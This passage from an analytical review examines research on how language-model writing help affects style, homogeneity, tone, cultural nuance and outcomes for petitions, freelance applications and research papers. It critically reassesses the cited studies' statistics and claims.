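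Counting such features directly gives a clearer result. Bestvater and colleagues compared web pages from early 2023 and 2026, using only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. A group of 27 marker words and phrases, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

The starting figures probably rest on few pages, because in early 2023 a page could qualify only if it was at most a few months old. Measured from the second half of 2023 instead, marker words rose by only 21%, from 21.4 to 26.0, but em dashes rose even more steeply, from 4.2 to 11.2. Stock phrasing has therefore spread on the open web, so the public's impression of a more uniform voice is understandable, although pages can share a few habits and still differ in most other ways.

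### Density and factual errors

Dolezal and colleagues measured density with gzip, and padding barely changes that measure, as the two library notices showed. They also define the compression ratio in two opposite ways. In the results, they divide the original size by the compressed size, so repetitive text scores high. In the methods, they give the inverse, which would make repetitive text score low, but still describe a high ratio as a sign of repetition. The mix-up hardly matters, because with a correlation of −0.02 neither definition would show a clear trend.

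The choice of text matters more, because a model can pad an article by adding whole paragraphs, such as an introduction that restates the title or a conclusion that repeats the advice, and a test of only the longest paragraph will miss them. The methods later refer to a page's "visible text", so it is unclear whether every test used only that paragraph. Even if some tests used more, people had agreed that texts were getting longer as well as thinner, and the paper reports no test of length. The result gives no reason to think the public is wrong about padding.

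The evidence on false information is even thinner. GPT-4o-mini picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked them up. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that each person checked only five articles. That makes about 250 in all, or seven or eight a month over 33 months. The model was also told to skip vague statements, so the test could not detect a rise in claims too vague to check. Dolezal told the news site 404 Media that AI may be increasing the number of unverifiable claims.

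### Reconciling the open web with Reddit, Patch and arXiv

Sourati and colleagues found that writing on three websites was becoming more uniform in complexity, while Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in style across the web. Both results can be right, because stories can become more alike in sentence structure and variety of vocabulary without sharing more three-character sequences. The correlation of 0.24 that Dolezal and colleagues found also points towards greater uniformity, so the studies differ more in how certain the effect is than in its direction.

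A change is also harder to see across the whole web than on one site. The total variance is the variance within each kind of text plus the variance between kinds. Suppose that, for some feature of style, the variance within each kind of page is 1 and the variance between kinds, such as recipes, legal notices and poems, is 9. If writers of each kind become more alike and the variance within kinds falls by 30%, the total falls from 10 to 9.7, which is only 3%. On a forum with only short stories, the same change would reduce the total by 30%.

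The kind of machine text also matters. Much of the machine text on new websites appears to be fully generated, judging by He and Govindan's figures. A modest share of text with its own style can make a collection more varied, as the mixture formula for Reddit showed.

Finally, Sourati and colleagues had nearly five years of data from before ChatGPT, enough to test whether an existing trend had changed, whereas four months is too short for that. To compare the two studies fairly, someone would have to apply the same measure of style to one kind of web page at a time, over the same years and with length held constant.

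## Writing and polishing with a model: what changes in the text

Comparing the web before and after ChatGPT can show that writing changed, but rarely what a model did to a particular text. Experiments can show this because researchers either decide who gets a model or keep the original of every text a model edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) uses both designs and also compares peer reviews written by people with those written by models.

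### When a model writes most of the text

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without a model. Twelve of the 55 refused to let the chatbot write any of the essay, and others used it mainly for facts or advice. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, meaning the model had written less than 40% of their text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

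Heavy users took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase; a rise from 30% to 51% of essays, for example, would be about that large. The paper's introduction calls it a 70% change in stance, which is easy to misread as meaning that 70% of the essays changed. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone, and found the writing about as hard. Light users' essays and answers looked much like those of people without a chatbot.

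The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be more likely both to let the chatbot write their essay and to end up neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would remove this problem, though people who barely used the chatbot would dilute the effect. The result also depends on how GPT-4o classified the essays' stances. The loss of voice is more convincing, though unsurprising in people who let a model write much of their essay.

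The heavy users' essays were also less personal. They contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and they argued more from statistics and expert opinion. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a story-writing experiment, found that the more creative work writers left to AI, the less their stories relied on personal experience and the more they relied on popular genres such as fantasy and crime. Each story also mixed more genres, an average of 4.07 when AI did the most creative work and 3.45 without it.

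Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where a detector had classified 21% of reviews as machine-written. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score was 4.43 in the models' reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. The difference is 0.3 points, or 7%, although Abdulhai and colleagues give it as "a full point" in their abstract and 10% in their main text. The models' reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility, while people were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but reviewers who had a model write their review may also have read the paper less closely.

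### When a model edits a finished essay

Editing seems safer because the writer has already decided what to say. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the comments, and compared the models' versions with the students' revisions.

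The students made small changes that moved their essays in many different directions. Judging by embeddings, the models made larger changes and all moved the essays in much the same direction. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, while the students changed the share of any word class by less than about 5%. The models also used 37 to 54% more positive emotional words and 24 to 38% more negative ones. The paper's introduction exaggerates this by saying that both roughly doubled.

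Essays can move in a common direction without becoming more alike. Suppose two essays have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If an editor adds (1, 1) to both, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their cosine similarity rises to 0.8, but the distance between them does not change. Abdulhai and colleagues also say that the edited essays were less diverse and lay in a part of the embedding space where no student's essay had been. Their main evidence for this is a set of two-dimensional plots, which leave out most of the information in an embedding. There is therefore better evidence that editing moved the essays in a shared direction than that it made them more alike.

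The paper claims that models change an essay's meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but the measurements in its appendix suggest that these changes are relatively small. Without the expert's comments, a request to revise for grammar shifted the essays by an average of 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini. A request that the paper calls "minimal" shifted them by 0.347 and 0.240, about five to nine times as much. But that request was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so its results are weak evidence about light editing.

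The expert's comments also make the shift harder to interpret, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Adding them to grammar requests roughly tripled the shift measured with a second encoder, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. A model given advice about the argument may change it even if the rest of the request asks only for grammar corrections. Some shift is also unavoidable, since correcting a sentence changes its embedding even if the meaning stays the same, and correcting the same kinds of mistake could move many essays in the same direction.

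Individual edits are clearer evidence. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. A writer who skims the edited version could easily miss the change. Grammar edits can therefore go badly wrong, though one example doesn't show how often they do.

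### Polishing short messages

Tone often matters more in a message or a comment than in an essay. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (November 2026), Zhimei Chen and Mu Chen studied how much of a writer's tone readers can still recover after polishing. "Dynamic range compression" is a term from audio engineering for narrowing the gap between loud and soft, here by making the loudest parts of a recording quieter.

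Chen and Chen collected 33,841 messages that people had already labelled for qualities such as toxicity (roughly, how hostile a comment is), politeness, irony and empathy. Four models with downloadable weights polished the messages. As a control, a translation program turned each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it. The researchers then trained other programs to judge each quality from the original messages and ran them on the new versions. For most qualities, they measured how much of the signal remained with this ratio:

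retention = (correlation of readings with human labels after polishing) / (the same correlation before polishing)

For toxicity, the correlation fell from 0.830 to 0.345 after Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, a retention of 42%. Retention above 100% means the program did slightly better on the polished messages.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 42% | 94% | 92% |
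| Politeness | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress | 86% | 101% | 98% |
| Empathy | 95% | 105% | 100% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% |
| Topic | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Share of original text changed | 36% | 10% | 21% |

Llama reduced hostility and rudeness but kept irony, empathy and topic almost intact. For example, it turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. Sourati and colleagues trained their programs for guessing traits only on original texts, but Chen and Chen also retrained their program on polished ones. The retrained program recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, which suggests that polishing had actually removed most of the information.

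The result depends heavily on the model, since Qwen3-14B changed little and lost little. All the readers were programs, so the study doesn't show what people would notice. The writers also didn't ask for their messages to be polished, and people who insult strangers online may be among the least likely to use a writing assistant. The program could still rank the rewritten messages by empathy, but Llama made nearly all of them sound more empathetic and more distressed, including the calm ones.

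The sender may want the message to sound less hostile, and the recipient may be grateful. Losing the hostile wording matters more to someone who has to find the angriest or most abusive messages in a large pile. In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages with Llama, a ranking by toxicity found 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

### Do people who use the same model write more alike?

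Unlike these two studies, experiments on co-writing were designed mainly to measure whether different people's texts converge. The first ones are older than most of today's models. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, which was a base model, and a third with InstructGPT, which had received further training on human feedback.

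GPT-3 and InstructGPT each supplied about a third of the text in the essays people wrote with them, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He compared the essays' main points by their shared wording. Average similarity was 0.1536 for people writing alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT, which is 8% higher than without a model. This supports the view that the training a model gets after it learns to predict text reduces variety. The phrases that writers typed themselves were no less varied, so the extra similarity came mainly from the model's text.

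Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested a lighter kind of help. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request three-sentence story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether AI had helped. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness covered a story's suitability for its audience and for publication.

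Stories by people with access to the model's ideas were also more similar to one another, by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. This is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unassisted stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but everyone is left with a narrower range of stories.

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, meaning that average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece will score as more like the others than a randomly chosen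 unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

This is a small effect, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that publication bias explained it. It was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they did very open-ended exercises. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of an open-ended exercise. The studies covered ideas and visual art as well as writing, so the pooled figure is not an estimate of the effect on polished emails or essays.

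There is also some evidence that the similarity persists when people stop using AI and do a new task, but it comes from only a few studies, as do the results from outside the laboratory. Padmakumar and He found that people's own phrases stayed varied, which doesn't necessarily conflict with this evidence, since they observed people only while the model was helping. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research, a person stays in charge and the model assists. The effect could be larger when people hand over most of the work.

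### Convergence towards Western styles

If everyone's writing moves towards the same norm, some people's writing will change more than others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

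The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. To see which group's writing shifted more towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writers 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian writing. The larger shift among Indian writers is evidence that the suggestions favour Western styles, but the difference is small.

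A program that guessed the writer's country from the emails alone was right 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the program had lost most of its advantage over that simple rule. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. As with the three residents' letters, texts became more alike while the vocabulary within some of them became more varied. Indian writers' type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) rose to the American level.

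Examples from the texts illustrate some of these numbers. People who described Diwali without suggestions mentioned the goddess Laxmi and earthen lamps, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth. One unassisted writer described biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney. An assisted writer praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The assisted descriptions are accurate, but they contain fewer details that an outsider wouldn't already know.

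Changes in what people chose to write about are less certain. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and three assisted essays by Indian writers were about sushi, compared with none of the unassisted ones. An Indian public figure was the choice of 13 out of 24 people (54%) without suggestions and 16 out of 36 (44%) with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The statistical tests of similarity also understate the uncertainty, because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations although the pairs come from only 118 people. A test that allowed for repeated use of the same writers would estimate it better.

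Research papers may be moving in the same direction. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) covers 5.6 million English-language publications from 2021 to 2024 by authors from non-English-speaking countries, and reports that AI-assisted papers moved closer to American scientific writing than other papers did. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* suggests a likely reason: models' training text leans heavily towards standard American English.

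### Who benefits from polishing

Many of these researchers may be glad to sound more American. Writing in a second language takes longer, exposes authors to bias from reviewers, and has often meant paying for professional editing. A paper can also become easier to read without sounding more American, so gains in clarity are separate from convergence in style. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), adoption is growing fastest among the researchers who have the most to gain.

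*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these gains, analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. It looked for the first paper on which an author appeared to have used a model, then compared the author's output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using one.

| Authors | Increase in papers after adoption |
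|---|---|
| Asian names, at institutions in Asia | 43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the archive |
| Caucasian names, at institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% to 46.2%, depending on the archive |

A name and an employer are crude signs of someone's first language. An author who starts writing more papers for some other reason also gives the detector more chances to flag one, which would make the model seem to have raised the author's output. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown causation. But the larger increase among probable second-language writers is what one would expect if models make writing in English easier.

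Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without a model's help, but less likely if a model had assisted. Editors who took sophisticated English as a rough sign of careful work can no longer rely on it. This may be fairer to researchers whose English made their good work look weak, provided editors don't turn to famous names and universities instead, a risk that Kusumegi and colleagues also raise.

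Less skilled and less confident writers can benefit too. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people who had scored low on a test of creative word association gained the most. When these writers could get up to five ideas from GPT-4, readers rated their stories as up to 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable. This brought their ratings level with those of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, also found that people did better on creative tasks with AI than without it. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of workplace research, describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser.

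Some writers may give up more of their own voice than others. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 British survey in which young people who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI output, while those who struggled with writing were more likely to use it unchanged. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, AI suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Both groups saved about a third of their time. The claim in that paper's abstract that Americans gained more efficiency refers to the gain per accepted suggestion.

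A second-language writer's draft may also express their meaning poorly. Polishing could then bring the text closer to what they meant, even as it changes their words. Abdulhai and colleagues' user study can't test this because it included only native speakers. Asking second-language writers which version is closer to what they meant would test this more directly than comparing embeddings.

### Can a writer keep their voice?

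The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Chen and Chen tried four requests on the same messages, with these results for toxicity, the signal that suffered most:

| Request | Llama: text changed | Llama: signal kept | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation | 6% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 36% | 42% | 10% | 94% |
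| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Sound more professional | 63% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

The grammar request, which included an instruction to change nothing else, worked well with both models. Abdulhai and colleagues' request to "revise this essay for grammar" had no such instruction. Asking a model to keep the tone was less reliable. Qwen complied by changing almost nothing, while Llama rewrote as much as before, and its rewrites still lost a third of the signal. The request to sound professional did the most damage, and people writing to an employer or a client might well choose it.

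Writers can also easily write the text themselves and ask the model only for facts and advice. The light users in the essay experiment mostly used it this way, and they felt that their essays were in their own voice. Because they chose this approach, they may have been more confident writers to begin with.

Personalised systems are designed to give writers fuller help while preserving their personal style. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people write difficult emails with existing tools. Several could tell that a draft sounded wrong but couldn't say what they wanted instead. One complained that models always open with "I hope this message finds you well" and replaced it by hand every time. "Finds you well" was also among the model's most common suggestions in the Indian and American writers' emails.

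PersonaMail has the user describe the relationship and the situation before it drafts an email, lets them revise one part at a time, and saves their edits for later use. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for drafts from a standard chatbot interface. Later emails also took 42% less time. The gains are large, but the test was small, and quality scores don't measure whether the emails sounded like their senders or whether different people's emails stayed different. Fine-tuning a model on one person's writing might capture more of their style, but few people will do this for an email.

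## Petitions and job applications: better-rated writing without better results

People who ask a model to improve a text usually want something from its readers, such as a signature, a job or a good review. The petition site Change.org and the freelance-work site Freelancer.com record both the text and what happened next. On both sites, AI tools made the writing much more polished but did not clearly improve results overall.

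### A ten-week delay in Australia

In October 2023, Change.org gave all its users in the United States, Canada and Great Britain a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Australian users got it about ten weeks later, a delay that company staff attributed to internal logistics. Corpus and colleagues used the delay as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control determine who gets a treatment. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and based their main analysis on 277,496 English ones from the four countries.

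Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the countries that got the tool and subtracts the change in Australia over the same period. Here is an example with invented shares of petitions that reach ten signatures:

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the tool | 40% | 37% | −3 points |
| Australia | 35% | 37% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is −3 − 2 = −5 percentage points. Looking only at the countries with the tool would give −3, and comparing the two groups only after the launch would give 0.

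The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, but the trends were parallel before the tool existed, and a test using a fake launch date in October 2022 found no effect. Australia was the only control country, so anything that affected only Australians during those ten weeks, such as the national referendum of October 2023, could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. A second analysis added New Zealand and India to the comparison and gave similar results.

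The estimates also measure the effect of having access to the tool, which some writers did not use. Just before the Australian launch, a purpose-built detector flagged AI use in 58% of petitions in the other three countries and 18% in Australia, where people could still use ChatGPT. The effect on petitions written with the tool was therefore probably larger than the averages below.

### Better ratings but no more support

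| | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +55 words | 49 to 62 |
| Median reading level | Grade 8 | +1.5 school grades | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.048 to 0.050 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.583 | +0.055 | 0.051 to 0.059 |
| Reached ten signatures | 38% | −4.65 points | −7.74 to −1.55 |
| Had a comment within 30 days | 25% | −1.11 points | −4.12 to 1.90 |

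Petitions became 50% longer, harder to read, more varied in vocabulary and more similar to one another. Versions of the paper give different starting levels of similarity. The February 2026 version gives 0.583, which makes the increase in similarity 9%, while the figure of 0.240 cited earlier would make it 23%.

Corpus and colleagues had 14 graduate students rate the writing quality and persuasiveness of 417 petitions from before and after the launch on five-point scales. Average quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 (d = 0.96) and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12 (d = 0.86). Both effects are large. A d of 0.96 means that a random petition from after the launch would be rated higher on quality than a random earlier one about 75% of the time. But the students didn't know the communities involved and never had to decide whether to sign a petition.

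Actual readers gave no more support than before. The share of petitions with at least ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points, and the change in comments was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's appendix gives slightly different estimates, −5.20 for signatures and −1.94 for comments, which lead to the same conclusions. Ten signatures is a low bar, but Change.org now notifies a petition's assigned decision-maker when it reaches that number, according to its page *Impact, Victories, and Proof Points* (2026).

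The tool may not have caused the fall in signatures, though there is no sign that it helped. Petitions also changed in ways that had little to do with prose. For example, the share that named a decision-maker dropped from 21% to 11% across the four countries. When Corpus and colleagues adjusted for this and several other features of petitions and their writers, neither outcome changed significantly.

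The number of people starting petitions didn't change noticeably, which makes it less likely that an influx of weaker writers hid a benefit. Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,553 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart.

| Had access to the tool for | Length of second petition compared with first | Odds of a comment compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither petition | +6% | −13% (not significant) |
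| Only the second | +39% | −29% |
| Both petitions | +6% | −40% |

(The paper's text gives 32.6% and 34% for the middle row, but its own ratios work out to 39% and 29%.)

People who gained the tool between petitions wrote much more the second time but were less likely to get a comment, so newcomers probably don't explain why the tool brought no benefit. These results don't show that the tool drove supporters away, because the decline in the middle row is not significantly larger than the one in the top row. The decline was also steepest among people who had the tool both times.

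### How much of the similarity comes from length

Part of the rise in similarity may come from the length bias that Liu and Shu identified, since Corpus and colleagues report no correction for it.

The petition data would allow a fairly clean test of whether length explains the rise in similarity. Among 139,084 petitions on government topics, access to the tool did not significantly increase length, though it still made the vocabulary more varied and the text harder to read. If similarity also rose within this group, length would be an unlikely explanation, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

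Word counts offer some evidence that doesn't depend on embeddings. The share of petition titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% before the tool to 4 to 5% afterwards. The jump came around October 2023 in the three countries that got the tool first and around December in Australia, which is hard to explain by anything except the tool. Titles also became slightly less concrete. All the drafts came from one model with one set of hidden instructions, so some convergence is to be expected. Petitions clearly came to share more stock wording, but it is uncertain how much more alike they became overall.

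### Why cheap polish might stop working

Persuasive petitions did better before the tool launched, but this link weakened afterwards. In the sample that the students rated, each extra point for persuasiveness multiplied the odds of a comment by 2.4 before the launch and by 1.2 after it. For the odds of reaching ten signatures, the multiplier fell from 2.8 to 1.5. The links with writing quality also weakened, but not significantly, so there is little support for the paper's suggestion that one of them reversed.

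A theory from economics could explain this. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it costs less for people who have that quality than for people who lack it. Spence's example was education, but the same reasoning applies to writing. A tailored job application is informative when

cost to a skilled worker < benefit of sending it < cost to an unskilled worker

Suppose a tailored application raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $4. A skilled programmer understands the job at once and can write the application in time worth $2, while an unskilled one would need time worth $6. Only skilled programmers write one, so an employer who sees a tailored application can infer skill. If a language model then cuts the cost to ten cents for everyone, both kinds of programmer send tailored applications. If half of all applicants are skilled, so are half of those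 who send one, and the employer can no longer infer skill from a tailored application, however good it is.

Readers could likewise have taken a petition that took an evening to write as a sign that its author cared. The British Psychological Society's *Complexly worded petitions gather more signatures* describes an earlier study that fits this idea. It suggests that readers saw complex language as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign that the cause was important. It also notes that the causes behind the complexly worded petitions may in fact have been more important.

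According to the theory, if polish used to win signatures by making a petition stand out, then polishing most petitions removes that advantage and leaves average support about where it was, rather than lowering it. That is close to what happened on Change.org.

### Cover letters for freelance work

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the signalling account with 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants name a price and write a short cover letter, called a proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who has used it.

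The language model Llama 4 Maverick scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it was tailored to the job. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
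| Average score, all proposals | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average score, proposals written with the site's tool | – | 11.88 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

Proposals improved, but employers cared less about the differences between them. Before ChatGPT, a worker whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher could charge about $26 more and have the same chance of being hired. By 2024, this premium had dropped by 42%. Scores had also spread out, so the premium per point fell more steeply, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

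Employers had good reason to change their minds. Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers could no longer tell from the text how long a worker had spent.

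Galdin and Silbert point out that proposals' scores became more varied, with a standard deviation of 4.63 instead of 2.96. This seems to count against the idea that employers lost interest because all the proposals looked the same. But the score measures how well a proposal fits the job post, so it can't show whether proposals came to resemble one another. It does show that polish can lose its value even when proposals still differ widely in polish.

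In the paper's simulation, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT and assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Even under that assumption, the combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1%.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool more directly. Only some membership plans included it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. They used 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post.

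Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 5.2%, but this result did not hold when the analysis allowed for different trends in the two groups. Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Hiring, completed jobs and wages did not noticeably change.

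The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the tool, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. The signalling account predicts a drop for both when employers can't reliably distinguish them, because applicants who still do the work themselves no longer get full credit for it. The larger drop for letters written with the tool suggests that employers recognised some of them. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they remembered what applications used to look like.

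Applications don't necessarily become less informative when AI makes them easier to write. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it affects experts' writing compared with novices'. If AI raises an expert's pitch from 7 to 10 and a novice's from 4 to 5, the gap between them grows from 3 points to 5, making them easier to tell apart. On Freelancer.com, the gap narrowed because workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most.

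### Fluent prose in research papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose was associated with success for unassisted papers but with failure for assisted ones. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and counted a preprint posted since the start of 2023 as successful if it had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The newest papers had little time to get published, but the pattern held after they controlled for the month and the field. It also appeared in reviewers' scores, which publication delays don't affect, for all 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. Promotional language followed the same pattern.

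Signalling explains why complexity would stop predicting merit once anyone can produce complex prose, but not why it would start predicting the opposite. One possible reason is that complexity shows how much of an assisted paper the model wrote, and authors with weaker results may have left more of the writing to it. Another is that reviewers dislike prose that sounds machine-written, in which case their scores would partly reflect the writing and the research might be no worse.

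Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often disguises weak research. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The detector was run only on abstracts and probably missed authors who heavily edited the model's text, so the "assisted" group may consist largely of less careful authors. The link between prose and research quality could also change without the research itself changing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that research has so far followed established trends.

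### Attention, substance and effort

Employers may also have stopped responding to good proposals because they had too many to read. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. An employer who skims 60 letters will respond less to their wording, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

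Galdin and Silbert partly deal with this by counting only applications that the employer probably saw, about 12 per job before ChatGPT and 17 after. But clicks and scrolling don't show how carefully employers read them. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's reputation score became 22% more important for callbacks, and they interpret this as employers looking for a signal that is harder to fake. Limited attention would have the same effect, because the site lists applicants in order of reputation and a hurried employer starts at the top. But it wouldn't explain why a tailored proposal stopped predicting a five-star job, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

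Crowding is a poor explanation for the decline on Change.org, because the tool did not increase the number of petitions. Longer texts don't seem to explain it either. On government topics, petitions did not get significantly longer, yet the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.8 percentage points (only just significant), about as much as elsewhere.

Perhaps the tools improved the parts of a text that matter least. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised sections that had little influence on recruiters. Petitions need facts about a particular place or problem, which a model can't know unless the writer supplies them. The Transparency Project, a British charity that explains the family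 courts, heard from a woman whose Change.org draft cited a survey the charity had never run, in which 70% of parents supposedly disputed a court officer's report of their interview. She checked the claim before publishing, but other writers may not.

Writers may also do less to promote a petition that took two minutes to write. Most supporters probably arrive through links that writers and their friends share, so a small loss of commitment could cancel out the benefit of better prose. Corpus and colleagues propose this explanation but have no data on sharing to test it. They also consider whether readers suspected AI, but Change.org did not tell readers about the tool at the time. Suspicion also doesn't always reduce engagement, since AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn drew more reactions in another study.

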